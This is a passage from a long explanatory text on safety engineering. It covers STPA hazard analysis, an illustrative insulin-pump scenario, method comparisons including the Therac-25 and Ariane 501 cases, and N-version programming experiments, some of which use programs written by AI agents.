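| Too long | The controller continues a meal dose after glucose has become low | Insulin delivered while glucose is low |
| Too short | The controller stops a dose soon after starting it and gives no more until morning | No insulin for many hours |

Every entry includes the circumstances that make the command dangerous because, as Elizebeth and colleagues point out, designers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The system exists to deliver insulin, so the analyst has to work out when delivering it does harm.

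The uneaten meal appears in the "too long" row because the analyst asked when it would be dangerous for a dose to continue. The analyst did not have to imagine a broken part or even know that patients sometimes fall asleep before dinner.

The same analysis applies to the lander's "shut down the engines" command. The lander may tip over if the software withholds the command after touchdown, and it crashes if the software gives the command 40 metres up. The designers had paid close attention to the risk of cutting the engines too late, and their 50-millisecond limit left the software little time to check that the lander was on the ground.

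### A false belief about glucose

In the fourth step, analysts look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe control action. They also look for cases where the command is right but the system does not carry it out properly, such as when the tube is kinked. STPA therefore includes component failures among the possible causes.

Thomas works through a lander crash like that of Mars Polar Lander. The legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal in mid-air. It wrongly records that the spacecraft is on the ground and turns off the thrusters. An analyst can build a scenario for the insulin system in the same way.

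Suppose the manufacturer has dealt with the uneaten meal by making the controller cut off a meal dose when glucose falls below 80 milligrams per decilitre. The specification also requires the controller to keep using the last reading for up to an hour if it loses the sensor's radio signal, so that short gaps do not interrupt treatment.

- At 10 p.m. the patient announces a meal, and the pump begins to deliver six units over two hours. The patient falls asleep without eating.
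- At 10:30 the patient rolls onto the sensor and blocks its signal. The last reading is 95.
- At 10:45 glucose falls below 80. The controller is still using 95, so it does not cut off the dose.
- By 11 p.m. glucose is below 70. The low-glucose alarm uses the same stored reading and stays silent.
- At 11:30 the hour is up, and the controller stops the dose.

At three units an hour, the pump has delivered 2.25 units since glucose fell below 80. That is enough to lower glucose by another 112, which is more than the patient's current level.

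The sensor measured correctly throughout, and the controller followed its specification. The designers would have expected a sleeping body to block a weak radio signal now and then, which is why they wrote a rule for gaps in the signal. As on the lander, the software kept using a stored value after it was no longer true.

The scenario also shows why analysts need to repeat the fourth step after a design change. The cut-off at 80 was a sensible remedy for the uneaten meal, but it works only if the controller has an up-to-date reading. The rule for lost signals may have existed before the cut-off was added.

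### Turning an unsafe command into a testable requirement

Analysts can turn an unsafe control action into a safety constraint by reversing it. For example, "The controller continues a meal dose after glucose has become low" becomes "The controller must not continue a meal dose after glucose has become low". This gives designers a goal, but it is hard to test because it does not specify how low is too low, and the controller has access only to readings, not to the patient's actual glucose. The requirement for the lander's software was also correct but vague.

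The scenario supplies the missing detail. A more useful requirement would be:

*If the latest glucose reading is more than 10 minutes old, the controller must stop any meal dose within one minute.*

An engineer can test this on a bench by feeding the controller falling readings, cutting the signal at 95 and timing how long the pump keeps running. The controller passes if the pump stops within 11 minutes of the last reading. In the scenario above, a controller that passed would have ended the dose by 10:41, before glucose fell below 80.

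This requirement limits the danger without removing it. If the last reading before the gap were 81, the pump could deliver another 0.55 units in those 11 minutes, enough to lower glucose by about 27. The team would have to decide whether to accept that or stop the dose after five minutes.

A shorter limit would make the other hazard more likely, because each lost signal would interrupt the insulin. Leveson and Thomas give a real example of a safeguard that caused trouble in this way. Aircraft use thrust reversers to slow down after landing. Because these are dangerous in flight, software prevents pilots from using them until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. In 2012 a Tupolev landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches detecting weight on the wheels did not activate, and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed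 and increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

Analysts should check each new constraint against the table of unsafe control actions. For the insulin system, they might also require the controller to wake the patient after 30 minutes without a reading and to resume dosing within five minutes of the signal's return. They can test both requirements with the same bench equipment.

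### A robot for breast screening

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both guide words and STPA to MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that support a patient while a radiographer takes a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The patient has to hold several awkward positions. Some women with limited upper-body strength cannot do this, and staff cannot hold them in place because of the radiation.

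The team first mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, robot engineers and people with relevant disabilities, and consulted the Spinal Injuries Association. Their diagram had eight main steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient, with decision points between them. The team also wrote 19 initial requirements.

The team took its guide words from Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a version of HAZOP for computer systems. SHARD has five: omission, commission (doing something uncalled for), early, late and value (a wrong quantity or setting). The team applied them to 18 steps and decision points, left out combinations that made no sense, and recorded 77 deviations, 33 of which it graded high.

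Some of the grades show that a part's failure may matter much less than a wrong output. If a blocked camera prevents the robot from detecting the patient's posture, the radiographer can take over, so the team graded this an "annoyance". If the robot detects the wrong posture, it may move the patient's arms to suit it, and the team graded this high. Releasing the patient late causes discomfort, but releasing her early could make her lose her balance.

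The team used STPA only for actions by people. They found 35 unsafe control actions by radiographers or patients, 19 of them graded high, and seven common errors that could occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. Separating radiographers from patients was useful because they need different protection. A radiographer may approve a movement plan without reviewing it, which a better display could help prevent. A patient may be startled when the arms move, or find it hard to say that she is in pain, so she needs a way to stop the robot with very little effort.

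Using both methods, the team found that an X-ray could be taken too soon. It identified two possible causes, a faulty interlock using the guide word "early" and a hurried radiographer using STPA. To address both, a new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

The team revised all 19 original requirements and added eight. It also recorded which method had prompted each change.

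| Prompted by | Revised requirements | New requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Guide words only | 10 | 3 |
| STPA only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

The team used STPA for a much smaller part of the analysis, so these figures do not show that guide words are more productive. The study also offers only weak support for its claim that either method alone would probably have missed hazards, because nobody tried either method alone on the whole system. A full STPA would also have covered the robot's own commands, and might have found many of the technical problems that the team assigned to the guide words.

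Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from a model of the procedure and expert assumptions, not from a robot in use. Some of the revised requirements, which they describe as testable, still need numbers. One requires a "minimum stabilisation period" after the patient changes position but does not specify its length, so a tester cannot tell whether a robot that waits half a second passes.

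### Objections to STPA

STPA can produce more results than a team can handle. Elizebeth and colleagues used it to study flights by electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, with a route between London Heliport and Silverstone as their example. They covered regulators, air traffic services and landing sites as well as the aircraft, and found 317 unsafe control actions. They took 110 of these through STPA's fourth step and identified 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. At that rate, all 317 would have led to about 1,245 requirements.

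Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA has turned out to be much cheaper than older methods. They cite presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method, so the claim needs independent support. Their stronger argument is that analysts can start STPA while a system is only a concept, when changes cost far less than in a finished product, and add detail as the design develops. The work on electric aircraft also produced requirements that regulators could use. After removing duplicates and setting priorities, Elizebeth and colleagues had 124, and existing rules and procedures did not cover 56 of them.

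Critics also object that the results depend on the analyst's model. If a command is missing from the control structure, nobody will ask when it is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. An analyst who modelled only the car, the driver and a thief would have had no reason to consider ferries.

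To make the work more systematic, Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This should make it easier to notice a missing scenario for a command already in the diagram, but it helps less if the command itself is missing. To find missing commands, analysts need people who know how the system is really used. Elizebeth and colleagues had pilots, operators, air traffic specialists and the regulator review their findings throughout. Even then, a model can be wrong if the experts are wrong about the system. An STPA team given Lockheed Martin's description of the lander's software might have been reassured just as the fault-tree team was.

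A more basic disagreement is over STPA's lack of probabilities. A manager with money for one improvement may want to know which scenario is more likely, and STPA doesn't estimate that. Leveson and Thomas consider this a strength because they think probabilities make sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and the behavior of software and people does not. They also distrust engineers' probability estimates for hardware. The maker of one type of aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

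Estimates can still be useful, even though the battery example shows that they can be badly wrong. The insulin manufacturer could measure how often patients block the sensor's signal in their sleep and how often they announce a meal but don't eat it. It wouldn't need a theory of why people behave as they do, and both figures would help it judge how urgently to change the rule for lost signals. An analyst can use STPA to find the scenario, then estimate the probability of the parts that can be measured.

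Without probabilities, analysts also have no obvious way to rank what they find. Elizebeth and colleagues note that STPA does not include a risk evaluation, so they added one. They scored each unsafe control action on the severity of the loss it could cause, how high in the control structure the command originated, and expert judgement. The experts considered five factors, including how easily someone would detect the problem and how likely it was, so the ranking relied partly on their opinions of probability.

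They stress that ranking is meant to decide what to deal with first, not to ignore the rest. But they ranked the unsafe control actions before the fourth step, when analysts look for causes, and took only the highest-ranked ones into that step. The other 207 were scored for likelihood before anyone had worked out how they might happen.

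## How complete is a hazard catalogue, and which methods find more?

Elizebeth and colleagues found 317 unsafe control actions in their study of electric aircraft, but they had no way to check how many they had missed. Proving that a catalogue is complete would require comparing it with a full list of the system's hazards, and the analysis would be unnecessary if that list already existed. An accident can expose an omission, but years without one don't prove the catalogue is complete, because the missing hazard may be rare.

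NASA's *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024) calls a hazard analysis "a guided human enumeration". People go through a set of items, such as parts, pipes or commands, and ask what-if questions about each. They can show that they asked every question about every item, but not that the set was complete or their answers were right.

Practitioners differ in how complete they claim STPA's results are. Klein (2025), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, describes the output of STPA as a "Comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". That could be true only if the team's diagram were complete and its answers correct. In MIT PSAS's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), three people spent about 50 hours in total analysing a programme that trains staff to use generative AI, and described the result as accurate but "Not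 exhaustive".

The number of hazards in a catalogue depends on how finely a team divides them. One team may write a single entry for a sensor that reads too high. Another may write three, one for each possible cause: a bad batch of chemicals, sugar on the user's finger and an electronic fault. The second list is longer, but the second team may not know anything the first doesn't.

### A classroom experiment

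*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to apply it. At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

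| Average per session | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement reported | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in the first row were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of all the right answers that somebody found. They had no list of right answers, so they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three averages add up to exactly 100%. The sum would have been higher if two groups had reported the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. Either no two groups reported the same requirement, which seems unlikely for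 a train door, or the total includes duplicates. In both cases, the 44% shows that the STPA groups wrote longer lists, but not what share of all the right requirements they found.

The STPA groups' lists may be longer partly because those groups worked for longer. If the FMEA groups had continued at the same rate for 116 minutes, they would have written about 40 requirements, rather than 33, for every 44 the STPA groups wrote. But the FMEA groups stopped with more than 20 minutes left, so they may have run out of questions.

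The second row is also open to doubt because the researchers sorted the requirements into types partly by using a list of control flaws from a book by Leveson, STPA's developer. STPA prompts people to look for those flaws, so it had an advantage.

The 21 students produced only nine lists, three for each method, so one unusually long list could have changed a method's average considerably. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that the sample was small and that students may not represent professionals. Only five of the students had any background in safety analysis, and an engineer with 20 years' experience of FMEA might get much more out of it than a student with two hours' training. STPA took the longest here, whereas Leveson and Thomas say it costs much less than older methods, but a two-hour exercise for beginners is a poor test of what STPA would cost on a large project.

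The study counted every requirement equally, which is its most serious limitation for anyone worried about catastrophes. A requirement that prevents a mid-air collision added no more to a group's score than one that prevents a minor nuisance. The researchers also did not measure how many requirements were wrong or unnecessary. A method with a shorter list could therefore have found more of the fatal hazards.

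### Comparisons on real systems

Professionals have compared the methods on real systems, but the people who developed STPA took part in several of the comparisons. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, argued that the standard aviation procedure is of limited use for complex modern aircraft. In 2014, Leveson and colleagues had compared the two on an aircraft's wheel brakes and reported that STPA found hazards the aviation procedure omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. This is consistent with the questions each method has analysts ask. Still, a method's developers have an interest in the result and know best how to use the method.

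Some reported successes also came from analysing a system a second time. According to Kim's slides on using STPA for subsea equipment, engineers had already applied standard methods to the US missile defence system when two people spent three months analysing it with STPA. They found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. The flaws must have been serious, but a new team using the standard methods might have found some of them too.

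*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more demanding test, sponsored by the FAA. Specialists from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the United Nations' civil aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessment. The organisers waited until after this analysis to show them the incidents and flaws that had come to light in service, which neither the participants nor the original teams had known about. The participants reported that they had used STPA to find real flaws that the original teams had overlooked.

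Checking an analysis against hidden events is useful because they provide at least a partial list of the hazards it should find. But this list puts the standard methods at a disadvantage. When a standard assessment finds a hazard, designers usually deal with it before the aircraft enters service, so it is less likely to cause an incident. The incidents that do occur therefore mostly involve hazards that the standard methods missed or underestimated, and almost any other method would look good by comparison. A fairer test would also include the hazards the standard assessment caught and check whether the STPA teams found them.

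Most participants also believed STPA would catch problems like those of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they said this after both accidents, when they knew what had gone wrong. Thomas and Van Houdt collected the findings through surveys, interviews and discussions, so many are expert judgements rather than measurements. Thomas is also a co-developer of STPA.

Comparisons disagree on whether STPA finds everything that older methods find. Elizebeth and colleagues cite several in which it did, and Kim reports the same for a Japanese spacecraft that engineers had also analysed with a fault tree. But Elizebeth and colleagues also cite a comparison on a forward collision avoidance system for cars, in which STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. On that evidence, a company that replaced FMEA with STPA would miss some component failures.

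The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, looked at the same question for digital controls in nuclear plants. Its 2013 comparison included FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA, according to Idaho National Laboratory. EPRI concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems, and it later worked with Sandia National Laboratories on a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

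In NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), the transcript of a meeting with the US nuclear regulator's advisers, EPRI's Ray Torok explained one advantage of combining methods. Analysts who start from the parts spend much of their time on failures that don't affect safety. If they first worked backwards from the serious outcomes, they would know which parts to examine closely. Torok guessed that this might shorten a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages. But analysts would then skip any part that nobody had connected with a serious outcome, and FMEA is useful partly because it makes them examine those parts too.

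### Google's trial of STPA

Google has applied STPA to its services, where the loss is more often an outage than a death. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, report that each analysis took a matter of weeks. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The company found hundreds of scenarios that could cause problems across several of its most complex systems, and engineers were able to address them before they caused an outage.

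One example is a program that manages quotas of computing resources. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the program lowers the quota. Lowering it is unsafe if the new quota is less than the service needs. Google's engineers had concentrated on how the program calculated the new quota and given less attention to how it obtained usage figures, a process that involved several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic.

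In 2021 the program received a figure that was far too low for a critical service. It scheduled a cut to the service's quota but delayed it for several weeks so that someone could step in. Nobody did, because the system did not notify anyone. The program then lowered the quota and caused a significant outage. As with the Mars lander, the software acted correctly on false information.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not make clear whether engineers analysed this program before the outage or after it, when they would already have known where to look. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say they have used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems. But they do not report how many of the hundreds of scenarios engineers already knew about, how many could have caused a serious outage, or what another team would have found in the same time with a different method. The trial is good evidence that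 STPA can find useful things in software, but much weaker evidence that it finds more than other methods.

How much an analysis finds also depends on who does it. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* (Holthaus) describes a real analysis in which a four-box diagram, drawn with help from experts on the system, showed that one controller lacked information it needed. Google began training staff in 2021 with a class of 40, but found it hard to teach people to draw useful diagrams in two days. Only about half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop on the whole method attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas, 2026) describes an audit of another STPA effort, which had gone on for years without producing the expected results.

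### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams analyse the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the insulin system, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. (These figures, like all those for the insulin system, are illustrative.) The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, which is half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, then its 30 are half of the total:

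40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the teams have listed 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about ten remain unlisted. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 80 if the teams shared 15 hazards and 50 if they shared 24. Deciding which hazards are shared can be difficult, because one team may write "overdose after a missed meal" where the other writes "controller continues a dose during a low".

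The calculation also assumes that the second team was just as likely to find a hazard the first team had missed as one it had found. Both teams will probably find the obvious hazards and struggle to find the same obscure ones. The following table shows how the teams could then produce the same lists even if there were more hazards than the calculation estimates.

| | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total |
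|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the system | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Found by the first team | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by the second team | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by both | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by neither | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The teams would still estimate a total of 60 hazards and believe that ten remained, when 25 actually did. Nearly all of those 25 would be the hard ones. Hazards that neither team would ever think of, perhaps including a faulty update sent to every pump, make the error worse, because another 25 of these could exist without changing the estimate.

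Teams that use different methods can produce the opposite error. If one team used FMEA and the other used STPA, they might share only five hazards simply because one looked at parts and the other at commands, and the formula would give a total of 240. The requirements for the breast-screening robot in the previous section have the same problem. The formula gives 20 × 14 / 7 = 40, but this means very little because a single team used both methods and applied them to different parts of the procedure.

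The calculation is better at showing that a catalogue is incomplete than that it is complete. If two similar teams use the same method and find few of the same hazards, they have probably missed many more, but if their lists mostly match, they may have found nearly everything or missed the same hazards. The estimate also doesn't show whether any of the missing hazards is catastrophic. A manufacturer could repeat the calculation for catastrophic hazards alone, but each list would have so few that one more or one fewer shared hazard could change the result a great deal.

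### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could be a cheap extra analyst. *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, by Okamura, Lavesson and Gorschek, applies AI models to STPA. The pipeline covers losses, hazards and the concept of operations, a document describing how people will use a system.

Asking experts whether a model's suggestions look sensible is only part of a fair test. Suppose a manufacturer has 50 hazards in its catalogue for the insulin system and asks a model for its own list, which has 80 entries. Reviewers match 30 of them to hazards in the catalogue, reject 38 as duplicates or impossible, and accept 12 as new. The 12 are a gain, though the reviewers had to check 80 entries to find them. The model also missed 20 hazards in the catalogue, which a score based only on its 80 entries would not reflect.

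To find out whether a model can analyse an unfamiliar design, testers also need a system whose problems are not public, as the FAA's specialists had. A model trained on accident reports may point out the danger of relying on one sensor in the 737 MAX because the reports mention it.

Running a model twice is also a poor substitute for a second team, because both runs have the same training and probably the same blind spots. If each run listed 40 hazards and 36 were on both lists, the overlap formula would give a total of about 44. The two runs would already have listed 44 between them, so the manufacturer might conclude that there was nothing left to find, even if its own catalogue contained hazards that both runs had missed.

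## Why do hardware failure lists not carry over to software?

Two copies of an ordinary program have the same faults because they contain the same instructions, and two runs of one language model also share their faults. These shared faults undermine any analysis that starts from a list of component failures, because such lists rely on three assumptions that usually hold for hardware.

Physics limits the ways a part can break. An insulin tube can kink, leak or come loose, and an engineer who knows what it is made of can list most of the ways it could fail. Manufacturers also sell many copies of each part, so they can count failures and calculate a failure rate. Separate copies also often fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) treats independence as a reasonable assumption for physical failures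 if the copies have separate housings and power supplies and are shielded well enough from their surroundings.

Hardware failure lists cover random failures, which come from wear or physical chance. A systematic fault is a mistake in requirements, design or code that causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. Hardware can have systematic faults too, but all software faults are systematic because instructions do not wear out.

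Suppose the insulin controller reduces each new dose by the amount of earlier insulin still acting in the body. It estimates that amount from the time since the last dose, and a programmer has written it to store clock times as minutes after midnight. The patient receives a dose at 11:50 p.m., which is minute 1,430. At 12:10 a.m., minute 10, the program calculates that −1,420 minutes have passed instead of 20. Its table has no entry for that number, so it sets the remaining insulin to zero and triggers a second full dose.

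Studying the physics of the controller would not lead an analyst to this fault. A worksheet row for "software gives wrong output" would cover every mistake a programmer could make, so it would not help anyone find this one. NASA avoided such rows by leaving software out of the Shuttle's FMEA entirely.

Counting failures would not give a useful rate either. The fault appears whenever a patient needs insulin shortly before and shortly after midnight, so its frequency depends on when people eat. Data from a hundred thousand pumps would show a lot about those habits but would cover only one program, since every pump runs the same code. Adding a second controller with that code would not protect the patient from the fault, because both controllers would make the same mistake at the same time.

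### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation, using an electron beam for shallow tumours or converting the beam into X-rays to reach deeper ones. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had equipped an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of that hardware.

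*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the fault tree that AECL drew up in March 1983. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to chance disturbances such as alpha particles. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL's report justified neither number, and Leveson and Turner give no unit for them.

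The figures may have been reasonable for chance disturbances. But the four in a billion given for "Computer selects wrong mode" covered only some of the causes, and a reader would have taken it as the probability of the event. If the figure was an hourly rate, AECL would have expected about 0.002 such events from all 11 machines running day and night for five years.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She was an experienced typist and quickly moved the cursor back to correct it. One part of the program had already used the first entry to set up the beam, which included about eight seconds of adjusting magnets. Another part used the corrected entry to position the turntable in the beam's path. The software apparently did not check that the two settings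 matched.

The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one ordered, so the operator pressed the key to continue, as she normally did when the machine paused. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the hospital was overdosed in the same way on 11 April and also died.

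After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. Leveson and Turner report that Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they found that the malfunction depended on typing speed. When an AECL engineer said he still could not reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster.

AECL had also looked for a broken part after an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. It blamed a small switch, modified the machines, and said in a letter that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had already received this letter when a patient developed burns in December 1985. They later said that, because of the reported improvement, they had not believed the machine could be responsible.

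### The same fault in another machine

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Students at the University of Chicago trained on one that sometimes blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers three times a week, then ran for months without trouble. Frank Borger, the physicist there, noticed that this happened when a new class arrived. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of those corrections triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on.

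An engineer who compiled a failure list from Therac-20 records would have entered this error as a frequent nuisance. But its frequency depended on who was typing, and it was only a nuisance because the Therac-20 had protective circuits that the Therac-25 lacked. Engineers can use a test bench to measure how heat and load change a motor's failure rate, but they would have had much more trouble predicting how a class of students would edit a form.

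After the accidents, AECL carried out a new safety analysis and gave every software event in its fault trees a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the 10⁻¹¹ in the 1983 tree was also an hourly rate, the new figure was ten million times higher. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares using one rate for all software errors to using one rate for every way a car can fail.

Other parts of the new analysis did not depend on the number. In the FMEA, AECL treated any combination of software faults as a single event, so analysts could not assume that one piece of software would catch an error in another. An outside consultant read the code for the most dangerous functions and found no path to an error in beam scanning or energy selection, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in that result. AECL therefore protected both functions with interlocks that worked without the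 computer.

### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, without a crew. About 37 seconds into the flight it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement, so that the main computer could switch to one if the other failed. Both had the same hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

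1. A routine for aligning the units on the ground was still running. Engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, although it served no purpose after lift-off.
2. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal speed and tried to store it in a format that holds nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number was too large.
3. The backup unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required.
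4. The active unit did the same in the next 72-millisecond cycle.
5. The main computer interpreted a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Shutting down a processor makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the damaged processor may send bad data and its backup probably still works. On Ariane 501, both processors were working until the software shut them down. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture of planning only for random failures and a belief that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault".

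The engineers had checked every conversion of this kind and found seven variables that could cause such an error. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those values small enough. The Board found no evidence that they had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification, so testers working from the specification had no reason to try it. In simulations of the whole flight, the testers replaced both units with software models.

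ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends that no sensor should stop sending "best-effort data". That is good advice for a rocket, which cannot pause in flight while a computer restarts. It would be riskier for the insulin system, where a controller that kept dosing on its best guess could cause an overdose. Stopping a meal dose is safer for the first hour but dangerous if it leaves the patient without insulin until morning. Analysts have to work out how a shutdown would affect each system, including when the backup shuts down too.

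### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

A designer who wants backup software without copying one program can use N-version programming, in which several teams write their own versions from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The benefits depend largely on how often the versions fail together.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million randomly generated cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference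 program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 such cases would be expected. In two cases, eight programs failed.

If two programs fail independently, one *a* times in a million and the other *b* times, they should share about *a* × *b* / 1,000,000 failures. The three pairs below have one program from each university.

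| Virginia program | California program | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8, 323 failures | No. 20, 936 failures | 0.3 | 323 |
| No. 7, 71 failures | No. 12, 427 failures | 0.03 | 71 |
| No. 6, 1,149 failures | No. 22, 9,656 failures | 11 | 15 |

In the first two pairs, the California program failed every time the Virginia program did, although students on opposite sides of the country had written the two programs. The programs in the third pair failed almost independently, and many other pairs never failed together.

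Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the chosen point at the end or in the middle. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

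### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's programmers were students who had written small programs for a class, without a disciplined process or enough testing. They also said that UCLA's own experiment, with stricter rules, had produced very few identical faults.

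In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They conceded that one such comparison might be unfair, because UCLA may have chosen especially difficult cases. Their better argument was that UCLA had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote then goes wrong just as it would with identical faults. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also found that failures were not independent, and its team included one of the critics.

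The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. That is correct for a system that must keep working. But Swedish railway engineers used two programs for signalling and switched the lights to red whenever the two programs gave different answers, so only matching errors would have been dangerous.

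Nor did the experiment show that voting is useless. The average program failed in 0.0007 of cases, while groups of three failed in about 0.00004, which is roughly 17 times better. If the programs had been independent, the figure would have been about

3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015

so the real groups failed some 27 times as often as a designer who assumed independence would have predicted. Knight and Leveson stressed that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others.

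AI coding tools have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and two studies have used them to revisit the question. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to various AI agents and obtained 48 working programs. These failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

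Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 never failed, which Ron and colleagues call strong evidence for the method. But 10,296 of those groups included at least two of the 27 programs that never failed on their own, which guaranteed the group a perfect record. Voting between different programs made the difference in only the other 1,548.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by language models fail independently, using 12 models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that improvement.

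### Three billion hours

Testers cannot practically show that software meets the aviation limit for catastrophic failures by running it and measuring how often it fails, without studying the causes. The software would need the same three billion failure-free hours as the aircraft itself, which would take one computer about 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers could finish in 34 years, provided each received different inputs. If the software failed even once, the engineers would have to correct it and start again, because the earlier hours would have tested a different version of the program.

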